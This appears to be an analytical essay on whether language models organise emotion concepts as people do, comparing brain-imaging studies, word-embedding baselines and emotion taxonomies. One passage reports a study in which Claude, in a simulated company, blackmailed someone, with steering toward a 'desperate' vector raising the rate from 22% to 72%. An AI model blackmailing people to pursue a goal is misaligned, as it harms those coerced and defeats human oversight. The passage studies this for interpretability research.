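In *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020), Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues scanned five people while they watched 2,181 of Cowen and Keltner's videos without sound. The researchers used the original study's ratings of the videos on 34 categories and 14 scales.

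The researchers first predicted each voxel's activity from the ratings. The categories significantly predicted activity in 73% more voxels than the scales did. The categories also did better in 368 of 370 brain regions, and the scales did better in none. Adding the scales to the categories increased the number of predictable voxels by only 1.8%.

They also estimated videos' ratings from brain activity and used the estimates to tell which of two videos a person had watched. This worked 81.9% of the time with the 34 categories and 68.7% with the 14 scales, compared with 50% for guessing. But 34 ratings can identify a video better than 14 simply because there are more of them. With 14 randomly chosen categories, accuracy was 75.4%, so about half of the advantage disappeared.

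Overlap among the scales may still partly explain the remaining advantage. Du, Lu and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the same ratings in *Bridging the behavior-neural gap* and found that a single component correlated above 0.83 with valence, safety and approach. The 14 scales therefore contain fewer than 14 separate pieces of information.

Emotion categories may also predict brain activity because they occur with particular content, as "craving" does with food. Horikawa and colleagues tested this by comparing the categories with features from an object-recognition network and with labels for content such as cats or sports. The categories predicted activity better than both in several parietal, temporal and frontal regions, which is good evidence that they add information to a description of the content. Horikawa and colleagues leave open whether these regions represent the feeling itself or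 a judgement that the scene is likely to evoke it.

When the researchers clustered the brain responses, videos that people rated high for disgust fell mostly into a few clusters, as did those rated high for sexual desire. Fear overlapped with horror, and romance with sexual desire, and each pair belongs to a single family in Shaver's model. But the researchers had first selected voxels that the emotion ratings predicted well, which makes some emotional grouping more likely. They also could not reliably predict envy, contempt or guilt from any region, perhaps because few of the videos evoke them. The brain data are therefore a poor test of where these emotions belong.

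### Emotions without a region of their own

One objection to all such comparisons is that emotions have no localised brain pattern for a model to match. In *The brain basis of emotion* (2012), a review of brain-imaging studies, Kristen Lindquist and colleagues found little evidence that each emotion category has its own brain region, such as the amygdala for fear.

Horikawa's results agree with this. Most emotions were predictable from many regions, and the regions for different emotions overlapped, but the overall arrangement was similar from person to person. Given one person's map of how well each region predicted an emotion, the researchers could pick the map for the same emotion out of five from another person 71.4% of the time, against 20% by chance. In *Distributed Neural Processing Predictors of Multi-dimensional Properties of Affect*, Bush, Inman and colleagues (2017) also used whole-brain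 patterns to predict valence and arousal in 32 adults looking at pictures.

Similarity analysis works as long as the patterns differ consistently, wherever in the brain they are. This addresses the objection about location but not Barrett's broader claim that episodes of the same emotion share no fixed features. A classifier can separate fear from anger using average differences, even if no feature is present in every episode of fear. A constructionist can therefore accept these results without accepting that fear is a distinct biological type.

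### Millions of odd-one-out judgements

Du and colleagues used the same videos and brain recordings to test two models from 2024. For each set of three videos, the models chose the one that evoked an emotional response least like the other two. Qwen2-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model that accepts video, made 7.1 million choices. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion parameters, made 5.5 million from written captions.

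The researchers converted these choices into a map on which each video has 30 coordinates, none of them negative. If **x**ᵢ is the list of coordinates for video *i*, the probability that *i* and *j* are the similar pair, leaving *k* as the odd one out, is:

exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) / [exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ⱼ) + exp(**x**ᵢ·**x**ₖ) + exp(**x**ⱼ·**x**ₖ)]

If the three products are 2, 1 and 0, for example, the probability is 7.39/11.11, or 0.67. The fitting procedure adjusts the coordinates to make the observed choices as likely as possible. It also penalises large coordinates, so that most end up near zero and each component is easier to interpret.

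Du and colleagues labelled each component with up to three of the human rating terms that correlated with it most strongly. The table shows the highest published correlation for terms related to Shaver's six families.

| Human rating | Qwen2-VL (videos) | Llama 3.1 (captions) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoration | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Romance | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Joy | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Surprise | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Anger | 0.46 | Not among the labels |
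| Sadness | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Fear | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The terms for love and fear are the clearest in both models. Anger is not a label for any of Llama's components, and sadness is barely one for Qwen's. The models may still make these distinctions, because a term can correlate with a component without being among its top three. Qwen's main surprise component is also associated with low control and low safety, which resembles the link between surprise and fear in Claude and Llama 405B.

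Du and colleagues describe both models as mixing categories with dimensions, because 15 of Llama's components and 13 of Qwen's have labels of both kinds. But they counted any correlation above 0.1 as meaningful, and a correlation of 0.1 accounts for only 1% of the variation.

Qwen's map matched the brain data better than Llama's map or maps based on the human category ratings, the scales or both together. In some voxels, Qwen's score was up to 160% of the best human map's. The paper concludes that similarity judgements capture the brain's organisation of emotion better than rating scales do, and that a model needs visual training to match the brain closely.

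The first conclusion goes beyond the evidence because no human made an odd-one-out judgement. The researchers simulated people's choices by calculating which two videos in each set had the most similar ratings. The human and model data therefore differ in both the judge and the task. Du and colleagues acknowledge the simulation and recommend collecting real human choices. Asking Qwen to rate the videos on the original 34 terms would also help separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the task.

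Noise in the human ratings may explain part of Qwen's advantage. Only 9 to 17 people rated each video, whereas each video appeared in about 9,800 of Qwen's choices.

Visual content is probably a more serious problem. To test how well each map separated 27 emotion categories, the researchers checked whether a video's category was among the three nearest on the map. It was for 98.6% of videos on the human category map, 72.4% on Llama's and only 70.1% on Qwen's, even though Qwen's map best matched the brain recordings. Qwen's advantage may come from information about what the videos show, since the people in the scanner were looking at the same images. The prompt also asked Qwen to describe each video's content before choosing.

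This explanation fits some of the regions where Qwen performed best, including high-level visual cortex and an area that responds to motion. It fits others less well, such as the inferior parietal lobule, where Horikawa's emotion categories had outperformed both object features and content labels. Du and colleagues could remove the same two sets of features from all the tables and check whether Qwen's advantage remains.

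The conclusion about visual training has a similar weakness. Qwen and Llama differ in size, developer and training data, and Qwen received videos while Llama received captions. Giving Qwen the captions would be a fairer test of what the videos add.

A good overall match can also hide particular errors, because a few mistakes have little effect on a correlation over thousands of pairs. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini matched people's emotion ratings of individual videos better than chance. But when a video showed someone's social approach being rejected, Gemini predicted interest and admiration, whereas people commonly reported awkwardness.

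### Electrical and magnetic recordings

In an appendix to their study of language models, Choi and Weber analysed scalp recordings of electrical brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG) from 123 people who watched 28 video clips. The clips covered four positive emotions, four negative ones and a neutral state. The researchers summarised the signals by frequency and mapped the emotions with the method they had used for language models, using only statistically significant classifier accuracies as distances. The map was again V-shaped, with the neutral state near the point.

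This resemblance is weak evidence of a shared organisation, because distances based on classifier accuracy can produce a V shape on their own, as in the maps of language models. The classifiers had only about three clips per emotion, so they may also have learned to recognise particular clips from their brightness, sound or movement. Choi and Weber do not describe testing the classifiers on new clips.

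They also report no numerical comparison between the EEG map and the model maps, though their alignment method would allow one. Seven of the nine EEG labels are also in GoEmotions, which is enough for a permutation test. They state that the parallel is not evidence that people and models encode emotion in the same way.

*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) found a difference between people and models in a study of speech. The researchers used magnetoencephalography, which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces, to record a speaker retelling eight stories in Mandarin and 22 people listening to them. Twenty other people and five language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rated 766 words from the stories on ten dimensions of meaning.

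Both sets of ratings helped explain how the listeners' brain activity followed the speaker's. The largest differences between people and models were for animacy, emotion and socialness. The difference for emotion is surprising because the emotion scale ran from very negative to very positive, and models usually match people well on valence. A close match in average word ratings may therefore not carry over to brain activity during a story.

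### What a correlation leaves undecided about mechanism

Two systems can produce the same similarity table in different ways. A spreadsheet of human ratings could match a brain region well without computing anything about a video. A match also does not show that the brain uses the information. Emotional patterns in the visual cortex could originate there or arrive as feedback from regions such as the amygdala. Horikawa and colleagues averaged activity over each video, so their data can't easily show which region responded first.

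Intervening on a system is a better test of how it works. Anthropic's researchers could add an emotion vector to Claude and observe the effect, but nobody can do the same to a human brain very precisely. Du and colleagues instead used their components to edit videos with a separate image-generation model. Increasing a fear component turned a peaceful campfire into a scene of a vehicle leaping through flames. This shows that the component carries information about frightening content, but it doesn't show how Qwen or a brain uses that information.

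A proposed experiment would show people pairs of videos that differ in only one component and measure the change in brain activity. But each edit changes what viewers see as well as the video's emotional effect, so the experiment would also need edits that change the picture just as much while leaving the emotion the same.

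## What word statistics and study design can produce by themselves

A language model could match a human taxonomy without organising emotions as people do. The match might come from the vocabulary of the model's training texts, from published taxonomies among those texts, or from the stories and emotion words the researchers chose.

### Word embeddings as a baseline

Long before ChatGPT, programs such as word2vec and GloVe represented words as lists of numbers, called embeddings. A word's embedding is the same wherever the word occurs, and it depends only on which other words tend to appear nearby. The invented counts below show how often four emotion words appear near four other words.

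| | wedding | gift | scream | attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delighted | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| grateful | 5 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| terrified | 1 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| furious | 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 |

The cosine similarity is 0.91 for "delighted" and "grateful" and 0.94 for "terrified" and "furious", but only 0.10 to 0.27 for pairs that mix a pleasant word with an unpleasant one. Counting neighbouring words, a procedure that has nothing to do with emotion, recovered valence but did not separate fear from anger.

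Real embeddings show much the same pattern. *Using Single-Trial Representational Similarity Analysis with EEG to track semantic similarity* (2021) mapped words by the similarity of their word2vec embeddings. The map's second dimension correlated almost perfectly with valence, but to their surprise, the researchers found no arousal information. *Disentangling Latent Emotions of Word Embeddings on Complex Emotional Narratives* (2019) likewise found that GloVe embeddings clustered by whether the words were positive or negative. *Block-Segmentation Vectors for Arousal Prediction using Semi-supervised Learning* (2022) suggests a reason. In its two sample texts, words of similar valence, such as "dying" and "cancer", appear close together, while arousing and unarousing words are mixed.

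Embeddings contain information about arousal, but finding it takes a deliberate search. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) looked for the directions in GloVe that best predicted human ratings of 13,915 words. The correlations were 0.73 for valence, 0.67 for dominance and 0.58 for arousal. The dominance correlation matters most for emotion families because it means word statistics hold some of the information needed to tell anger from fear.

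The same analysis shows how an axis can correlate well partly for the wrong reason. The low-arousal end of GloVe's axis has words such as "shelf", "drawer" and "cottage", and the high end has "murder" and "kidnapping", so the axis may separate household objects from crime as much as it separates calm from excitement.

A full language model does not always do better than GloVe on isolated words. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) placed 44,728 words on valence and arousal axes inside a model, and their positions correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. The paper attributes the low arousal correlation to the missing context, on which arousal depends. GloVe also lacked context but reached 0.58 for arousal, which suggests that missing context is not the whole explanation, although GloVe had the advantage of an axis fitted directly to word ratings.

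### Anthropic's remark put to the test

Sofroniew and colleagues remarked that a simple embeddings model, applied to their stories or even to the emotion words alone, "might uncover similar structure".

Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, tested this on the base version of Google's Gemma-2-27B, which has had no post-training. He had Claude write 205,200 new stories following Anthropic's design and repeated the analysis at a layer two-thirds of the way through Gemma. He then ran it again using only the fixed embeddings of the words in each story, averaged without regard to their order.

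| | Embeddings only | Layer 31 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cosine similarity of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The embeddings also gave similar clusters. Their adjusted Rand index against the ten clusters at layer 31 was 0.48, about the same as the lowest index between two k-means runs at layer 31 from different starting points (0.47). The average index between such runs was 0.69.

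The vocabulary of the stories already contains much of the grouping. Arousal seems to be the exception, but the test compared it with only the second component, so it may understate how much the vocabulary reflects arousal. In Gemma's early layers, arousal aligned better with the first or third component.

Gemma's embeddings are not a fully independent baseline either. Google trained them together with the rest of the model, so they may contain structure that the later layers needed. GloVe, applied to the same stories, would be a more independent baseline. Hollowell also compared the embedding clusters only with Gemma's own clusters, not with a human taxonomy. It is therefore still unclear how close word counts alone could come to Claude's score of 0.52 against Shaver's families.

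A structure that comes from word statistics can still be accurate. People write "terrified" near "scream" because frightened people scream, and a model that learns such regularities may be learning how humans organise emotion concepts. But the baseline should make a match with human models less surprising. Almost any system trained on English will probably show valence, so finding it in one more model adds little. Arousal in Gemma's later layers is more informative because the embeddings did not supply it in the same form.

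Word counts also can't explain how a model applies an emotion concept to a particular sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues compared messages about feeling an emotion with messages about not feeling it. In Claude's early layers, the vector for that emotion was active for both. By the late layers, it was nearly inactive for the negated version. Adding one "not" would hardly change an average of embeddings, so Claude is doing more than counting words here. But this doesn't show that it arranges the concepts differently from an embedding.

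### Taxonomies and ratings in the training text

Models are also trained on web text that includes emotion wheels, psychology textbooks and tables of word ratings, so a model that reproduces Shaver's families may have partly memorized them.

The risk that a model is recalling published material is highest for questionnaire answers, because a request to rate "gloomy" for valence closely resembles an entry in a published table. The risk is probably lowest for activations, since a story about a neighbour's fence contains nothing to prompt recall of a psychology textbook. Predicted words are somewhere in between. The wine-aroma test by Okawa and colleagues doesn't help rule out recall, because aroma wheels are published too.

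The models' answers to appraisal questions may also reflect training text about appraisal theory. *Too Categorical to be Human* takes its questions verbatim from Smith and Ellsworth's 1985 study, and many later texts explain the theory behind them. That could be why the models followed the theory more closely than the human participants did.

Researchers sometimes build published ratings into a study. In *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024), researchers chose the prompts for GPT-4o by testing them on 13,914 single words with known human ratings. This is sensible for getting accurate estimates for new expressions, but a prompt chosen because it agrees with a set of ratings can't provide independent evidence of agreement with those ratings.

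Researchers could test whether a model has memorised published word ratings by collecting new ratings of the same words from similar people, using the same questions. Every published average contains some chance error. If several of the people who rated "circus" happened to be afraid of clowns, for example, its valence will be a little too low. A model that memorised the ratings would tend to reproduce these errors, while one that learned only what the words mean should not. If the old and new ratings are equally reliable, a model that hasn't memorised the old ones should correlate about equally well with both sets. A clearly higher correlation with the old ratings would suggest memorisation.

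Comparing existing tables is not enough, because they differ in other ways. Gemma's second component had a correlation with arousal of 0.67 using the 1977 ratings that Anthropic used, 0.64 using the newer NRC lexicon and 0.50 using a third set. The 1977 ratings cover only 45 of the 171 words, while the NRC lexicon covers 161.

### Stories written to order

Claude's stories about "afraid" and "terrified" characters reflect how it has learned to use those words. Because it uses them similarly, the stories will be similar, and so will the vectors computed from them.

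Hollowell partly avoids this circularity, because Claude wrote the stories and Gemma read them. Gemma's clusters agreed with Claude's at an average adjusted Rand index of 0.66 over 50 runs of k-means, and the joy, anger and fear clusters matched best. Two models from different companies may organise these emotions alike, or both clusterings may reflect the same kind of story. The embedding results make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

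The stories seem to affect the vectors. Hollowell ran Gemma's vectors over 47,274 documents from other sources and looked at the 20 passages that most activated the vector for each of sixteen fear words. These 320 passages had only 72 distinct peaks, and "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20. He compares the whole fear family to a single detector for racing hearts. Anthropic had asked for bodily sensations in its story prompt, so a racing heart may be what the stories about fear had most in common.

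Another of his checks supports the idea that the arrangement also holds outside the stories, but less strongly than it appears to. For each pair of emotions, he measured how closely the activity of the two vectors rose and fell together across 723 of the documents. These measurements correlated at 0.91 with the cosine similarities of the vectors. A high correlation was likely from the start, because two vectors that point in nearly the same direction will rise and fall together on almost any text. Running the same check on unemotional documents would show how much support the correlation provides.

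However, the stories do not determine every cluster boundary. Claude's clusters group surprise with fear, whereas the Gemma clustering that Hollowell lists in full has a fear cluster of 29 words and a separate astonishment cluster of 12. Both sets of stories had the same writer and the same 100 topics, so unpleasant topics alone probably do not cause the two emotions to cluster together. This is only weak evidence that Gemma separates them, because the boundaries of the smaller clusters shift from run to run.

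Human-written text is the obvious alternative to Claude's stories. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025) report in *Emotions Where Art Thou* that the structure they found inside language models generalises to eight real-world emotion datasets. Hollowell also cites a study by Maheswaran and Desarkar in which emotion vectors from different datasets could replace one another with little loss. These results suggest that the structure is not entirely an accident of Claude's fiction, although the strength of the arousal component does depend on which model wrote the stories.

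Human text can still reflect the researchers' categories. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) describe a collection of about 400,000 Reddit utterances, which they balanced across seven basic emotions by classifying, rewriting and generating text. This process is likely to turn a comment that mixes anger with sadness into a clearer example of one or the other. If a model's activations then separate the seven emotions well, that is partly because of the editing.

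*AIPsy-Affect* (2026) points out that when a passage names its emotion with a word like "furious", researchers can't distinguish the model's response to anger from its response to the word. It lists the GoEmotions comments among the affected material and offers passages that evoke emotions without naming them. The dataset in *Do LLMs “Feel”?* and Anthropic's stories also avoid emotion words. But a story can avoid the word "afraid" and still mention a racing heart in every paragraph. Passages without emotion words therefore work best with controls that keep the physical details and change the emotion, such as a passage about a runner whose heart is racing at the end of an ordinary training session.

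### Emotion words chosen in advance

A study that starts with 171 emotion words can only group those words in different ways, so it can't discover a category that English has no name for. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared twelve models on a fixed list of 21 emotion terms. The fixed list makes the models comparable, but any agreement between them shows only that they arrange these 21 concepts similarly, not that any of them would have picked out the same 21.

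The number of emotions on the list also affects the results. When Hollowell repeated his analysis on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off the second component in two-thirds of the sets, and its median correlation dropped from 0.67 to 0.43. Two teams could therefore study the same model and disagree about arousal only because one used a shorter list.

Sparse autoencoders might avoid the problem, since researchers can train one without any labels. In practice, they often bring the labels back when they choose which features to study. Wu and colleagues chose theirs with words for 26 human categories. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports what can go wrong. In a Llama model, the features that responded most strongly to boredom, excitement and confusion turned out to promote other kinds of words:

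- for boredom, "wait", "waiting" and "patience"
- for excitement, "festival", "concert" and "camping"
- for confusion, "street", "city" and "sidewalk"

The paper concludes that these features represent scenes and were wrongly called emotion features. They may also indicate how the model organises the material. Waiting rooms and festivals could be more natural units for a text predictor than boredom and excitement.

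Feature selection can also create categories. If researchers keep only the features that respond to a single emotion, the sets for different emotions cannot overlap, regardless of how the model works.

The closest example of an emotion category emerging without researchers asking for it comes from a much older study, which Hollowell cites. In that 2017 study by Radford and colleagues, a network trained only to predict the next byte of text developed a single unit that tracked sentiment. Valence can therefore emerge without emotion labels in training, though one sentiment unit is far from a taxonomy. A more ambitious study would train an autoencoder on ordinary text, group its features by their effects on the model's output, and only then ask people to describe the groups, though someone would still have to decide which groups count as emotional.

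### Do human words describe the states?

A more radical view is that human emotion words misdescribe some of the states researchers label with them. Its main example is Claude's "desperate" vector. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) summarises the experiment, in which Claude could blackmail someone in a simulated company. Steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the blackmail rate from 22% to 72%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to zero.

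On the radical view, this vector represents the pursuit of a goal when few options remain, and the label "desperate" wrongly suggests panic. The evidence for this is two transcripts of Claude's reasoning. When steered towards "desperate", Claude planned the blackmail in about half as many words as when steered away from "calm", and expressed much less distress.

Two transcripts are very little evidence, particularly as they come from different interventions. Desperate people can also be coldly efficient, so short reasoning does not show that "desperate" is the wrong word. Researchers built the vector from stories about desperate characters, and any new name would have to fit those stories too. "Pursuing a goal with few options" is equally a human concept, though a less emotional one.

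The proposal would be more useful if it made different predictions. If the vector mainly tracks a lack of options, it should be more active for a dull scheduling puzzle with one remaining solution than for a character who feels desperate but has several ways out.

### Scoring rival taxonomies on the same data

Another taxonomy might score as high as Shaver's families, so Claude's score of 0.52 against them doesn't show that Shaver's taxonomy is the right description of Claude. The table shows the same calculation for the same 84 words with other taxonomies. In the version of Ekman's list used here, love belongs with happiness, and "disgusted" forms a group of its own. The last column gives the score Claude's ten clusters would get if each fell entirely within one of the taxonomy's groups.

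| Taxonomy | Claude's score | Score with no boundary crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Love and joy against everything else | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Four clusters of the Dutch and Indonesian study | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| Ekman's six emotions | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Shaver's six families | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Shaver's families with surprise moved into fear | 0.58 | 0.87 |

Shaver's original families score higher than Ekman's list and the Dutch and Indonesian clusters, but their maximum possible score is also higher. Claude reaches 57–58% of the maximum on all three, compared with 82% for the simple division by valence. Claude's clusters separate pleasant from unpleasant words fairly well, but they give no good reason to prefer Shaver's taxonomy to Ekman's.

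The last row shows how easily a researcher could improve the result after seeing the data. Joining surprise with fear would raise the score by 0.06, and the choice would seem justified because it has a precedent in Austronesian languages. Researchers should therefore specify the rival taxonomies before they look at the clusters.

Dimensional models belong in the comparison too, though including them would require comparing distances instead of groups.

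### Representing an emotion and being changed by it

Even a match that survived all these controls would only be a match between concepts of emotion. Goldenberg and Gross distinguish two functions of emotion in people: interpreting a situation, as when someone takes a noise downstairs for a burglar, and reorganising the person's response. In fear, attention narrows to the threat, decisions speed up, and the urge to escape lasts until the danger has passed. Goldenberg and Gross regard these changes as part of fear itself, not consequences of it.

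They find partial evidence in Claude for the first function, because its vectors track the emotional significance of a conversation. But people can respond to the same event with fear, excitement or indifference, depending on how they appraise it, and their brain activity varies between episodes of the same emotion. A consistent fear vector therefore looks to them like a learned representation of what "fear" means. They argue that the second function is missing, because the vectors influence what Claude writes as any other feature of the context does, without reorganising how the model processes information.

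The single fear vector is weak evidence that Claude's representation of fear is unusually uniform, because the vector is an average over many stories and would be a single direction however much they differed. To test for uniformity, researchers would have to measure the spread around that average. *Too Categorical to be Human* measured such a spread only in questionnaire answers, where noise in the human ratings explains part of the difference between models and people.

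Goldenberg and Gross support their second point by noting that the structure of a model's computation is fixed. But the weight a language model gives to each earlier word depends on its activations, so an emotion vector could in principle narrow its attention. Researchers could test this by steering a model with the "afraid" vector and measuring whether it gives more weight to threatening words or reasons more briefly before it acts. Anthropic's results favour Goldenberg and Gross on duration, because Sofroniew and colleagues found no sign that an emotional state of the assistant stays active throughout a conversation, although Claude can recover emotional information from earlier text.

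Goldenberg and Gross do not require a body or conscious feeling for emotion. They accept that a crowd can have collective fear, because its attention and decisions change together, and they would accept similar evidence from a language model.

The researchers' conclusion that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts is enough for comparing concept taxonomies. But it also suggests a different taxonomy that groups emotions by how they change later behaviour. Anger and fear are close together on Russell's circle, but they would probably be far apart in this taxonomy, because anger prompts people to confront something and fear prompts them to avoid it.

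### A better test

A more convincing comparison would start with texts not written to fit an emotion category. Several hundred people could each describe a recent event without using emotion words. Researchers would ask for quiet evenings, dull afternoons and pleasant surprises as well as quarrels and accidents, because many existing collections have few examples of calm or tired states. If the texts were new, no model could have been trained on them.

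People and models would then do the same task with the same wording. They could pick the odd one out of three descriptions, a task that requires no emotion labels and that the models in Du and colleagues' study did with videos. Each situation would need many human judges who each see many situations.

The researchers would run the same analysis on the human choices, the model's choices and the model's activations. They would fix the layer and the number of clusters (perhaps six) beforehand, and average the results over 50 starting points for k-means. They could report results for other numbers of clusters as secondary.

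Word embeddings of the same texts would set the floor for a model's correlation with human ratings, because they show what word statistics alone can produce. Agreement between two random halves of the human group would set the ceiling. In *Too Categorical to be Human*, the average ratings for each emotion correlated at 0.91 between two such halves, even though the ratings of individual situations were noisy. A model that also correlated at 0.91 with one half would match those people as well as the other half did.

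A score could then show how far a model gets from the floor to the ceiling:

(model − embeddings) / (people − embeddings)

If agreement with one half of the people were 0.35 for embeddings, 0.55 for the model and 0.75 for the other half of the people, the model would close half of the gap between embeddings and people, since (0.55 − 0.35)/(0.75 − 0.35) = 0.5. Resampling both the situations and the people would measure the uncertainty in that figure.

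The researchers would test the rival taxonomies last. A separate group of people would assign each situation to Shaver's families and Ekman's emotions, and rate it for valence, arousal, dominance and the main appraisals. The researchers would use these labels and ratings to work out which situations each theory predicts should be close together, then score the predictions against both the human and the model distances. If Shaver's families predicted the human distances best, but valence and dominance predicted the model's best, people and the model would organise emotion differently even if their distances were highly correlated overall.
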